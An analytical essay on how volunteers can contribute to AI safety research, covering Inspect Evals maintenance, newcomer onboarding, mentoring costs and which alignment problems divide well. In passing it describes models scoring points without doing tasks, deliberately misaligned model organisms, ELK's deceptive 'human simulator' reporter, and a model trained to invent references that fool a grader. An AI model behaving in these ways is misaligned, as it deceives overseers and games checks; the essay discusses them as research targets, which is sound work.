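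Later, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* asked for a report on whether the evaluation's name matched what it measured, and for an analysis of up to 100 transcripts from each model tested. It recommended using AI agents to prepare both because preparing them by hand took a lot of work. A human maintainer then read the code before accepting it.

Users still found plenty of errors. Arcadia Impact, which ran the collection before Generality Labs took over, asked for feedback in September 2025 and received detailed replies from six people at UK AISI and two at its American counterpart, CAISI. Some evaluations crashed, while others gave misleading results because a tool was badly configured or a model had found a way to score points without doing the task. An update to an outside library had broken some evaluations. Users didn't trust the evaluations enough to skip their own checks, so different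 teams repeated the same work.

As with Heartbleed, the worst errors are those that nobody notices when the program runs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes one in the code for a different set of tests. The code was supposed to pick out the letter of a model's chosen answer, but in long replies it sometimes picked out "I", which wasn't one of the options. For example, it could pick the "I" in "I think the answer is B". The bug changed safety scores by 32 to 41 percentage points, enough to alter the ranking of the systems.

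Such faults seem to be common in safety testing. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated auditor to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 published benchmarks. It found major problems in 25.7% of the tasks and in 42.2% of those about safety and alignment, compared with 13.2% in mathematics, where a question usually has one numerical answer. The 42.2% is a rough estimate because the auditor can be wrong too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports five kinds of error in its own code for checking safety benchmarks, none of them visible in the final numbers. The 42.2% also doesn't describe Inspect Evals in particular.

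Scores from before and after a correction may not be comparable. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* requires a new version number whenever a change could cause this problem. Without one, a researcher might think that a newer model was safer when only the scoring had changed.

Most of this maintenance is paid work. UK AISI has funded it through contracts since January 2025, and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported the coordination of the volunteer cohorts. For autumn 2025, the maintainers asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. They estimated that this covered about two-thirds of the engineering time needed to answer most submissions and bug reports promptly. They asked donors for another $50,000, which individual grantmakers helped provide. One of these grantmakers, Marius Hobbhahn, thought a large funder should be giving hundreds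 of thousands of dollars or more.

Some outside contributors also had funding. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* describes a person on a grant who planned to work for two months and stayed for seven. The maintainers accepted 25 of this person's changes to Inspect Evals. The project's main senior engineer in 2025, Matt Fisher, had started as a volunteer.

By 2026 the collection had more than 120 evaluations, and the maintainers could no longer keep them all reliable and compatible. On 8 May they stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that thorough checks made it too hard to contribute, but without them users couldn't tell which evaluations to trust. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and add an entry to a public list. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) shows that by September the maintainers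 had also restricted corrections to approved contributors.

A program checks that each entry on the list points to a fixed version of public code. An AI model then checks that the code matches its description and contains nothing malicious, though a maintainer can overrule the model. Inspect Evals doesn't require a listed evaluation to meet the old standards for validity and scoring. Volunteers can therefore share evaluations more easily, but each user has to find out whether the scores are valid.

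## How do newcomers become useful contributors?

A project short of reviewers, as Inspect Evals was, can hire them or train newcomers to review. But training takes time from experienced people who are already busy, and many newcomers leave soon afterwards.

Newcomers often start with a task that maintainers have marked for beginners. Others join a mentored programme that lasts months, or a hackathon, where teams try to finish a project in a few days.

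### What gets in the way

Igor Steinmacher and colleagues reviewed the research on joining open-source projects and identified 15 barriers. *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the five groups they fall into: social interaction, newcomers' previous knowledge, finding a way to start, documentation, and technical hurdles. For example, a good programmer may ask a question that nobody answers, or spend a weekend failing to get the software to run.

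Most people who try to join don't get past these barriers. *The First Issue Matters* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that only about 30% of people who tried to join made a first contribution.

### Tasks labelled for beginners

On GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code, maintainers can label a fault or request as a "good first issue" to mark it as a small job they think a beginner can do. A maintainer has to choose the task, explain it, answer questions and review the result. *A First Look at Good First Issues on GitHub* (Tan, Zhou and Sun, 2020) recommends choosing tasks that require limited skill and have an informative description and somebody available to help.

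Maintainers often fail to set aside suitable tasks for newcomers. Xiao, He and colleagues (2022), in *Recommending Good First Issues in GitHub OSS Projects*, called the existing tasks labelled for newcomers "often insufficient and inappropriate". *An Initial Exploration of the "Good First Issue"* looked at 858 such tasks. Newcomers had taken 279 and existing developers 340, while the other 239 were unfinished or out of date. The maintainers' failure is understandable, because an experienced developer can often fix a small fault faster than they can explain it.

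Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, followed 37 popular projects from July 2021 to June 2025. Newcomers submitted changes for 27% of the tasks labelled as good first issues, a share that stayed about the same throughout. But maintainers accepted 61.9% of those changes in the second year and only 42.2% in the fourth. Over the whole period, 3,300 labelled tasks led to about 590 accepted changes from newcomers, fewer than one for every five tasks.

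From January 2024, the share of issues that maintainers labelled for beginners also fell by about a third, although most individual projects showed no clear trend. Two projects cut back on labelling around the time they introduced measures against spam. AI-written submissions may have played a part, but Hoshikawa and colleagues call the evidence for this anecdotal. The length of a newcomer's code or description did not predict whether maintainers would accept the submission, so they can't use length to decide which submissions to read.

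Newcomers seem to benefit from a little help from an expert. Tan and colleagues studied 48,402 labelled tasks and found that newcomers were more likely to solve one if an expert took part. Experts had commented on about 70% of the tasks, typically one expert making two comments. However, newcomers who succeeded with an expert's help were less likely to contribute again than those who succeeded without it. Tan and colleagues suspect that people who need no help are more able and more determined to begin with, which would explain the difference even if help doesn't drive anyone away.

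Hao and colleagues studied 45,865 successful first contributions and found that newcomers were more likely to stay if there was a moderate amount of discussion before they wrote any code, especially if project members joined in. Cheerful comments did not help, perhaps because they contained less technical information. The analysis adjusted for newcomers' previous experience but could not measure their enthusiasm, which may account for some of the difference.

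About 48% of these newcomers contributed again, and only 11% made ten or more further contributions. Labelled tasks therefore produce a modest number of small fixes and far fewer regular contributors.

### Three months with a mentor

Google Summer of Code pays people to work on an open-source project under a mentor from that project. According to Google's *GSoC 2022* (2022), 1,054 contributors completed projects of about 175 or 350 hours that year. The stipend was $5,500 between 2013 and 2015, so participants were closer to paid interns than to volunteers. The mentors are volunteers, though, and Google (2026) warned applicants that mentors were receiving hundreds of requests.

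*How Long and How Much* (Silva, Wiese and colleagues, 2017) traced 367 students from those three years. About 82% of the software projects had accepted at least one change from a student, but the figure fell to about 54% when the researchers counted only newcomers. A student can therefore complete the programme without adding anything to the software.

About 43% of the newcomers were still contributing more than a month after the programme ended, 26% after six months and 16% after a year. These figures overstate retention, because the researchers measured the time to each student's last change. A student who returned once after a year to correct a spelling mistake would count as having stayed for a year.

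Many students never planned to stay with the project they joined. In *Google Summer of Code*, Silva, Wiese and colleagues (2019) surveyed 141 students in the program, and about 44% would not have taken part if they couldn't have put it on their CV. That is a reasonable motive, but a project that hopes to gain a maintainer should expect most students to leave once they have the credential.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a similar part-time programme in AI safety. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects and ran online from 16 February to 16 May. SPAR described the work in its spring 2025 round as voluntary. Participants in that round typically worked 5 to 20 hours a week and mentors 2 to 10, which comes to 26 to 130 hours per mentor over 13 weeks.

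Mentors get help with their own research, and participants get a research question and somebody to tell them when they are going wrong. Mentors don't have to be senior. SPAR looks for mentors with research experience like that of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Even so, SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places.

AI Safety Camp relies on project leads in the same way. In 2026 it asked each collaborator for about 140 hours, which is less than a medium-sized Summer of Code project takes. Research is also less predictable than adding a feature to a program.

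SPAR requires a midterm and a final report, which gives every project a deadline and something for others to read. SPAR also says that past participants have published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. But without a count, nobody can tell whether one project in five led to such a paper or one in fifty. To compare programmes by their research, organisers would need to publish how many projects started, how many finished, how many led to a paper and how many were still active a year later.

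### 298 applicants and 15 participants

One organiser set up a five-week programme for people who wanted to work on what the organiser considered the hard part of alignment. It attracted 298 applicants, about half of them with PhDs, but only about 15 took part. The organiser explains why so few took part in *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*.

The first mistake was to promise personal feedback to the first 300 applicants. The organiser had expected to hand this job to more technical teammates, but nobody else on the team had everything it required: technical knowledge, clear writing, a sense of what alignment research needs and several free hours a day. If each reply took 15 minutes, 298 replies would take about 75 hours. The team also spent several days repairing software that a teammate had written to help rank the applicants, when ranking them by hand would have been faster.

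The team also had to write a research guide for each track, which was much harder than the organiser expected. Even a short guide required a lot of reading and new mathematics. Finding a problem worth five weeks of a newcomer's work requires a good understanding of the field, so writing a guide takes much of the same expertise as mentoring. The programme started two weeks late and was somewhat disorganised at first.

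The organiser blames the delay for most of the lost participants. That is plausible, but filling in a form takes little effort, and many of the 298 might not have turned up anyway. The organiser lists several benefits, including new team members, but no research results from the participants.

Next time, the organiser plans to allow at least three months for preparation, begin with a reading list, and promise feedback only to the first 50 applicants. One reader suggested starting on time and sending feedback a month after the programme, or not at all. That would have been better, because accepted applicants may find something else to do if the programme starts late, and rejected applicants can wait for feedback.

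### A weekend hackathon

A hackathon requires much less commitment. Apart Research runs AI safety hackathons in which teams work on a problem over a weekend and submit a short report. Participants get teammates, a deadline and comments from judges, and the most promising teams can get help to continue.

Experienced people do most of their work before and after the event, when they prepare the problems and judge the reports. If 60 teams submit reports and two judges spend half an hour each on every report, the judging takes 60 hours. If three of the reports lead to finished research, that is 20 hours of judging for each, not counting any help the teams receive later.

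A weekend hackathon is a poor setting for an experiment. Four people working 20 hours each have 80 hours in total, slightly more than the 75 that EleutherAI allowed for repeating one experiment. But they can't wait three days for a model to finish training, or start again on Wednesday after finding a mistake. A hackathon report is therefore best treated as a proposal with some early evidence, and the number of projects that continue afterwards matters more than the number submitted.

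Good preparation can help outsiders contribute quickly. Marshall and colleagues describe a contest called Mapping Dark Matter, in which entrants measured the shapes of faint galaxies. It ran on Kaggle, where contests usually last weeks or months, and offered $3,000 in prizes. More than 70 teams submitted over 700 entries, and their measurements were several times more accurate than those in comparable earlier contests. The organisers supplied plenty of example data that needed very little explanation, and a public ranking that changed with each entry. However, most of the teams were from universities, so the contest mainly shows that researchers can move quickly into another field.

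### From classifying galaxies to asking questions

Galaxy Zoo's forum let some volunteers move from classifying galaxies to doing their own research, such as the work on the Green Peas. Marshall and colleagues therefore call the project an "engine of motivation".

In the later Space Warps project, a small team of volunteers went on to model possible gravitational lenses with software the scientists provided. In a small test, their combined results were as accurate as the experts'.

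The organisers then tried to help more people make this move. Their Quench project let volunteers classify galaxies that might have formed in a collision, explore the data with online tools, discuss what it meant and help write a paper. About 20% of those who had classified galaxies went on to the later stages, a much larger share than in Planet Hunters. But only ten people worked on the paper, and in 2014 it was still unfinished because the professional astronomers were short of time. Marshall and colleagues concluded that volunteers need a lot of help from professionals once they have to read or write scientific papers.

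Quench could lose most of its volunteers at each stage and still benefit, because their classifications were useful even if they did nothing else. AI safety programmes rarely start volunteers on work that is useful by itself. A SPAR participant who leaves after two weeks has probably used several hours of a mentor's time and produced nothing. Reporting a faulty evaluation to Inspect Evals is more like classifying a galaxy for Galaxy Zoo, since one good report is useful even if the volunteer never returns.

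### Scotti's rules for open projects

Paul Scotti has led volunteer research on medical AI through Discord, an online chat service. Two of his projects, which reconstructed images from recordings of people's brain activity, led to papers at NeurIPS and ICML. His *How to structure open science collaborations online* gives advice based on this experience, much of it about limiting the time spent on people who will leave.

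A newcomer first watches a group video call and reads the project's notes. They then get a small, unimportant task, such as copying the code and reproducing one analysis. Scotti avoids private calls with people until they have shown they are reliable, and asks them to post questions in the public channel, where anyone can answer. The leader and the most dependable contributors do the urgent work. Scotti is happy to give an important task to two volunteers at once in case one disappears.

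He is much more generous with credit. Anyone whose code helps the research can be an author, even if the paper doesn't use the idea they explored, and a separate statement explains who did what. He also recommends giving volunteers shared computers. When a sponsor stopped paying for these, everyone had to use their own machines and the work slowed a lot.

These rules select people who can already work independently more than they train those who can't. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that newcomers who succeed without an expert are more likely to stay, but the rules probably also turn away some people who only need help at first. Scotti also thinks the leader should be the main contributor, ideally a PhD student or employee who would do the project anyway. His two papers are therefore good evidence that volunteers can add to a project with a committed leader, but weak evidence that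 they could manage without one.

### When does mentoring repay its cost?

Suppose a mentor's only aim is to get more research done. Let the onboarding of each newcomer take *h* hours of the mentor's time, and let a share *s* of newcomers stay for *w* weeks. Each person who stays saves the mentor *v* hours of work a week but needs *r* hours of supervision. If those who leave produce nothing, onboarding repays its cost when

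*s* × *w* × (*v* − *r*) > *h*.

Suppose onboarding a newcomer takes 10 hours of a mentor's time, and a quarter of newcomers stay for 26 weeks, close to the share of Summer of Code newcomers who lasted six months. Each works eight hours a week, doing what would take the mentor three hours, and needs one hour of supervision. The mentor therefore gains two hours a week, or 52 hours in total, from each newcomer who stays. Onboarding four newcomers takes 40 hours and one of them stays, so the mentor gains 12 hours overall. It takes 20 weeks to break even, which is longer than a SPAR round.

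| Assumptions | Share who must stay for 26 weeks | Weeks to break even if a quarter stay |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 19% | 20 |
| Onboarding takes 5 hours | 10% | 10 |
| Supervision takes 2 hours a week | 38% | 40 |
| Supervision takes 3 hours a week | No share is enough | Never |

Supervision matters most. If checking a newcomer's work takes as long as doing it, the mentor never recovers the time spent on training, even if every newcomer stays. This is a serious risk in research, where checking a result sometimes means repeating the experiment.

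A test task like Scotti's can greatly improve the outcome. Suppose 20 people apply and five of them would stay. Onboarding all 20 takes 200 hours, and the five who stay contribute 260, a net gain of 60. Now suppose the mentor first spends half an hour per applicant on a test task, and eight pass, including four of the five who would stay. The time spent falls to 90 hours and the contribution to 208, so the net gain rises to 118 hours, even though the test rejects one person who would have stayed.

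Most participants may last the full three months in a programme that selects them. Suppose a SPAR mentor spends 52 hours (four a week for 13 weeks) mentoring three people who each work 10 hours a week. The mentor breaks even if doing the same work alone would have taken 52 hours. The participants work 390 hours in total, so they need to be about 13% as productive as the mentor. But if only one project in three produces anything usable, the participants in that project need to be 40% as productive to make up for the other two.

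Some newcomers also become mentors, which the formula leaves out. In one study of scientific software cited by Silva and colleagues, 18% of Summer of Code students became mentors. In their own broader sample from 2013 to 2015, they found only 12 mentors among 367 students, or about 3%, though the most recent students had had little time to become mentors. A mentor who takes four newcomers a round would produce a new mentor in one or two rounds at 18%, but in about eight rounds at 3%. Of the 53 mentors who answered the 2019 survey, 38 had taken part in three rounds or fewer. Some of them were probably still mentoring, but at 3% a programme would have to find most of its new mentors from outside the newcomers it had mentored.

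## Which alignment problems can be divided among volunteers?

Whether mentors get back the time they spend on newcomers depends on the problem as well as the people. A mentor can check a reproduced test score in minutes but may need days to find the flaw in a new theory of how AI systems come to have goals. Organizers can use the five conditions (modularity, fine granularity, easy integration, easy checking and access) to roughly compare problems before recruiting anyone.

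### Eight kinds of work

Writing test questions is easy to divide among volunteers. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge published in 2025, nearly 1,000 contributors wrote 2,500 questions without needing to see one another's work. Checking the answers was harder. The non-profit FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research and estimated that about 29% conflicted with it. The exam doesn't measure safety, but safety tests also need correct answers.

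The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm caused by AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, and editors compare it with news coverage before adding it. On Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, people can look up internal parts of a model and suggest what those parts respond to.

Some researchers train small models to have a flaw, then test whether their methods can detect or remove it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad advice in one narrow area, such as medicine, and the models then gave harmful answers about unrelated subjects. This worked even on a model with half a billion weights, small enough for an ordinary gaming computer.

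Designing oversight methods means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran the Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize, an open contest for one such method.

| Kind of work | Fit | Main reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing test items | Good | Each item stands alone, but an expert has to check the answer | Humanity's Last Exam |
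| Cataloguing incidents | Good | One report is useful by itself, and editors can check it against public sources | AI Incident Database |
| Labelling parts of a model | Good | A program can score each label | Neuronpedia |
| Replicating published results | Good if the model is public | Everyone knows the target number in advance, though some runs need costly computing | EleutherAI's 2026 sparse autoencoder project |
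| Building research tools | Fair | Small fixes are easy to hand out, but every change needs review and upkeep | Inspect Evals |
| Training small models with known flaws | Fair | People can train models separately, but someone must confirm that each flaw is real and worth studying | Turner, Soligo and colleagues' models |
| Designing oversight methods | Poor | A useful idea requires understanding the whole problem, and few people can judge it | ELK prize |
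| Theory of goals and agency | Poor | Nobody can say which partial results count as progress | The five-week programme with 298 applicants |

These ratings are judgements, and a good organiser could improve several of them. Checking cost explains most of the differences.

### Replication as a list of tasks

Suppose a paper reports that a probe can tell when a model is lying. It gives results for four public models on three sets of 500 statements, and the accuracy is about 90% each time. An organiser could divide the replication like this:

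1. Two volunteers each write a program that follows the paper's method, without seeing each other's code.
2. The organiser runs both programs on one model and one set of statements, and settles any differences.
3. The organiser posts twelve tasks, one for each combination of model and statements. A volunteer claims a task, runs the agreed program on a fresh sample of 500 statements and uploads the score with a full record.
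4. A script compares the score with a pass range set in advance. If the score falls outside the range, a second volunteer repeats the run.
5. One person writes up all twelve results.

The first step takes extra labour, but all twelve runs use the same program. One bug could therefore shift every result in the same direction, and more runs would not reveal it.

The pass range has to allow for chance. If the true accuracy is 90%, a score from 500 statements has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The original score has the same standard error, so the difference between the two has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A faithful replication should therefore be within 3.7 points of the published figure 95% of the time.

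If each faithful run has a 95% chance of falling within the range, there is a 46% chance that at least one of twelve will fall outside it (1 − 0.95^12). A single failure therefore justifies repeating the run, but not accusing the original researchers of a mistake.

Most replication work needs little supervision, and a volunteer who completes one task and leaves has still contributed something. But a successful replication only confirms the published number. A probe meant to detect false statements might be detecting length, because the false statements in the test tend to be longer. Thinking of that possibility and designing a control for it is harder to put on a task list. Volunteers also can't repeat an experiment on a model that its company has withdrawn.

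### Scoring a label

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a model's internal activity. Each feature has a number at every word of a text, called its activation, that shows how strongly it responds. A volunteer reads the passages where a feature's activation is highest and proposes a label, such as "names of rivers". Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a game based on this kind of labeling.

In the same year, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to score such labels, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A person or language model that has seen only the label reads new passages and predicts the activation at each word. A program then scores the label by calculating the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

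Here is a made-up example with two competing labels for the same feature:

| Word in the passage | Real activation | Predicted from "names of rivers" | Predicted from "water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Nile | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| lake | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| rain | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label "names of rivers" scores 0.99, and "water" scores 0.54. Anyone can propose a better label and see whether the score goes up, so volunteers don't need to vote. Foldit players could check changes to a protein's structure in much the same way.

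The result depends on which passages the organiser picks. Without "lake" and "rain", the two labels would get the same score. A fair test therefore needs near misses, and volunteers could usefully look for them.

A high score also doesn't show what the feature does. A feature that is active on the names of rivers might help the model write about geography, or it might have almost no effect on the output. To find out, researchers can raise or lower the feature's activation and see how the output changes. Even a thousand accurate labels may not help anyone judge whether a model is safe if they don't cover the features that matter for safety.

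### What would count as half a theory?

If researchers understood what it means for a trained model to have a goal, they might be able to check a model's goals before its developer releases it.

A definition of having a goal has to include a chess program but exclude a falling rock. It isn't enough to require that a system's behaviour maximises some score, because everything meets that requirement. For example, the rock maximises a score that is 1 for doing exactly what it did and 0 for anything else.

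Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a better test for agency in *Discovering Agents* (2022). Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock is not an agent by this test, because it would fall whatever the consequences.

Suppose a volunteer proves that a definition like this identifies the goal of every agent in a toy world of nine squares. We could not easily say how much closer that brings anyone to identifying the goals of a language model, because the proof might extend to larger systems or might depend on something only toy worlds have. In Polymath8, everyone could see that a gap of 4,680 was better than one of 390,000, even though nobody knew how low the bound could go. A theory of goals has no such number, so an organiser can't list the remaining tasks and a reviewer can't easily say whether a contribution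 has completed one.

Volunteers can still look for counterexamples, such as a system that clearly has a goal but fails the test. Each one is a small contribution that others can check quickly. The ELK contest also relied on counterexamples.

### Ten minutes at a time

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, directly tested factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a complex problem by breaking it into small questions, each of which someone can answer without knowing the whole problem. Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, had proposed training AI systems in roughly this way. Many copies of a system would each do a little work that people could check, and together they would solve problems that no single copy could. The proposal works only if the problems can be divided in this way.

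In an early experiment called Relay, 103 programmers volunteered to solve mathematical programming puzzles in shifts between September and November 2018. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to somebody who had not seen the earlier work. Ought (2018) described the experiment as a way to see which strategies people would come up with when the software did not impose a structure.

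The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The relay was therefore probably much less efficient than solo work, but the comparison is rough because the players were new to the method, there was no comparison group of people working alone, and 15 of the puzzles had chains of five people or fewer.

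The longest chain had 41 people and took nearly seven hours of work. It failed at least partly because of a mistake in one line of code, which nobody could find in a ten-minute shift. One player remembered spending a whole shift reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step. For example, one puzzle needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a person could write without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

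Ought also built software that arranged questions in a tree, so that each person saw only one branch. It then switched from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of experts' work (Ought, 2019). That looks easier, since a judge has to assess an answer instead of producing one.

### Judging a film review in fragments

Ought (2020) gives the main results, from an experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert:

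1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations."
2. The expert then built an argument that the claim was true, with several smaller claims and short quotations to support each one.
3. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged every step.
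5. The argument passed only if the combined judgement on every step was favourable.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. When participants saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the most favourable settings for combining the judges' estimates, the method passed 11 arguments, ten of them for true claims. However, it rejected the other 14 arguments for true claims, and its overall accuracy was 69%.

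Ought chose those settings after seeing the data. Under two other reasonable settings, accuracy fell to 59% and 55%, not much better than a coin toss. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The people who wrote the claims and arguments worked for Ought and knew the experiment's purpose, so the method might do worse on arguments written by outsiders.

Compounding errors help to explain why the method rejected so many true claims. The arguments had about four steps on average. If judges approve a sound step 80% of the time, and their mistakes on different steps are independent, they will approve a sound four-step argument only 41% of the time (0.8^4) and a sound ten-step argument 11% of the time. Dividing an argument into smaller steps therefore helps only if judges become more reliable on each step.

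Some steps could not be judged in isolation. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The evidence for this meaning was scattered through the review, and the second expert could not fit it into a 200-character quotation.

According to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, Ought finished these experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a tool for forecasters. Elicit later became an assistant for reading scientific papers, and Ought (2023) reports that it became a separate company. When Evans shared the film-review results online, the researcher Wei Dai commented that they did not seem very conclusive and asked why there had been no further updates. One of Ought's founders later described Elicit as a bet on the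 same idea of dividing up work, with software doing many of the pieces.

The results are discouraging for projects that want to split hard problems into ten-minute tasks for strangers. They are weaker evidence about volunteers who give eight hours a week, because those volunteers have time to read the whole review.

### A prize for Eliciting Latent Knowledge

ARC's contest invited people to solve the whole problem instead of dividing it into parts. Suppose a camera films a diamond in a vault, and a model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the lens. The predictor's internal calculations may distinguish the theft from an ordinary day, but the video looks the same to a person.

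Researchers would like to train a second model, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions honestly. They can reward it for correct answers only on questions that people can answer themselves. ARC used the term "human simulator" for a reporter that gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. It will do as well on those questions as an honest reporter, but it will say that the diamond is safe when the thief has fooled the camera. ELK is the problem of training the honest reporter instead.

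The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if ARC could then defeat it with a new one. This was a clever way to define partial progress on a conceptual problem, although a strategy that survives many counterexamples may be no closer to one that survives them all.

One winning idea, from Sam Marks, was to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. For example, in a series of thefts, the thief might put up the picture faster each time, until the camera no longer catches the switch. Between the last two attempts, an honest reporter's answers would barely change, but the human simulator's would jump from "stolen" to "safe".

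ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its model of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes its meaning, so an honest reporter would also change its answers abruptly and incur the penalty.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight of them a total of $70,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals in the whole contest and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

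The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it. But most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. Sixteen of the winning individuals or teams proposed versions of one strategy, rewarding the reporter for being useful to another AI system.

The contest's design may have encouraged this duplication. Entrants all started from the same long report and sent their proposals to ARC privately, so most could not see that someone else had already proposed their idea. In a Polymath project, participants post half-formed ideas publicly within minutes. There was some sharing, however. A commenter on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* had won an earlier prize partly thanks to another person's comment, and suggested giving that person a quarter of the money.

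Judging was also difficult. ARC acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It had two researchers at the time, so if each proposal took two hours to assess, 197 proposals would have occupied both for about five weeks.

ARC also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start working on it, and was willing to pay for ideas it already had. The contest should therefore be judged partly on how well it trained and recruited people. It also produced some new ideas, but that does not show that a larger crowd would have found many more.

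### Anthropic's list

Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists problems the company would like other researchers to work on. It groups them by subject and does not discuss which would suit volunteers. The sorting below is a judgement based on the five conditions, and others could reasonably move several items.

| How well it divides | Research directions | Reason |
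|---|---|---|
| Well | Testing capabilities; realistic tests of jailbreaks; comparing models with different personas; testing whether a model's written reasoning is faithful | Many separate tests or comparisons, each fairly small |
| Fairly well, once someone builds a shared test | Monitoring a model's outputs or internal activity; detecting anomalies; removing dangerous knowledge; defences that adapt to attackers; detecting honesty; learning from weak supervision or easy examples | People can try methods separately and compare scores |
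| Poorly | Measuring alignment; understanding what a model is "thinking"; supervising models despite systematic errors; using AI to improve its own supervision; governing groups of AI agents | Researchers do not yet agree on what to measure, or the parts depend on one another |

Problems also differ in who can be given access to them. Anthropic thinks that tests of whether a model can help develop weapons of mass destruction belong in secure laboratories working with governments, even if the questions divide easily. Jailbreak tests are more open to volunteers. Anthropic would like to know which attacks real people find with different amounts of resources, because people often come up with simple attacks that automated methods miss.

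The work of measuring alignment is hard to divide among volunteers because even the questions are unclear. Anthropic describes some of these questions as "vague or ill-defined", though the answers might determine whether a future model is considered safe to release.

### Looking under the street lamp

The problems that divide well may be less important. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most people in the field are like a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because that is where the light is. In his view, people who try the central problems tend to get stuck and give up, while those who choose easier ones have results to show. The easier problems then attract more money and newcomers, even if nobody intends this.

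Volunteer programmes could strengthen this effect, because organisers who need tasks that volunteers can finish in a weekend and a script can check will rarely choose developing a theory of goals.

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* makes the related complaint that AI safety has no shared statement of its problem and that independent researchers mostly work with small models. It adds that large companies offering outsiders access or fellowships encourage them to work within the companies' existing frameworks. Anthropic's list might have this effect, although Anthropic calls it a "tasting menu" and says it is not comprehensive.

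Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to defending measurable work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They recommend starting from an important goal and choosing a task that tests progress towards it, because researchers without such a test can easily fool themselves. Nanda would agree with Wentworth that an easy task can be irrelevant, but a hard problem is also a poor choice if, after years of work, nobody can tell whether any of the results are right.

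Wentworth and Dai had a similar disagreement about factored cognition. Wentworth thinks ordinary companies have already shown how badly people divide intellectual work. He argues that a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law will usually write a worse contract together than one person who knows both. Dai replied that many failures in companies arise because employees want different things, a problem that many copies of one cooperative AI system would not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

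Dai's reply is less helpful to volunteer projects, whatever its merits for AI systems. Volunteers do want different things, including credit, experience and jobs.

Volunteers can help improve tests, monitors and replications, which will find real problems if dangerous future systems are similar to today's. But accurate measurements of current models may reveal little about very different systems. Anthropic thinks that measuring fairly superficial properties is enough for current chatbots but will not be enough for more capable systems in high-stakes settings. That is a reason to do the divisible work without assuming that it covers the whole problem.

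### Changing the problem

A better formulation can sometimes make a problem divisible. Anthropic suggests this for one of the hardest problems on its list, supervising a model when the supervisor makes systematic mistakes. A model that is more capable than its supervisor can learn to give wrong answers that the supervisor rates highly. Researchers can't tell whether a new method of supervision has fixed this if nobody knows the right answers.

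Researchers can build a test from questions whose answers they already know. For example, they could write a flawed marking program that accepts any wrong answer with an impressive-looking reference, then train a model on its marks until the model learns to invent references. They would give volunteers the model and the flawed marks but not the answers. Each volunteer could try a different way to get honest answers from the model, and a program could score the results against the hidden answers in minutes.

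This version meets the five conditions fairly well, but it is a smaller problem than the original. Volunteers might find a method that catches invented references and nothing else. The organisers could guard against this by holding back a second test with a different kind of flaw and running only the best methods on it, as Foldit's researchers did with laboratory experiments. Even then, human supervisors' real mistakes may be subtler than any the organisers thought of.

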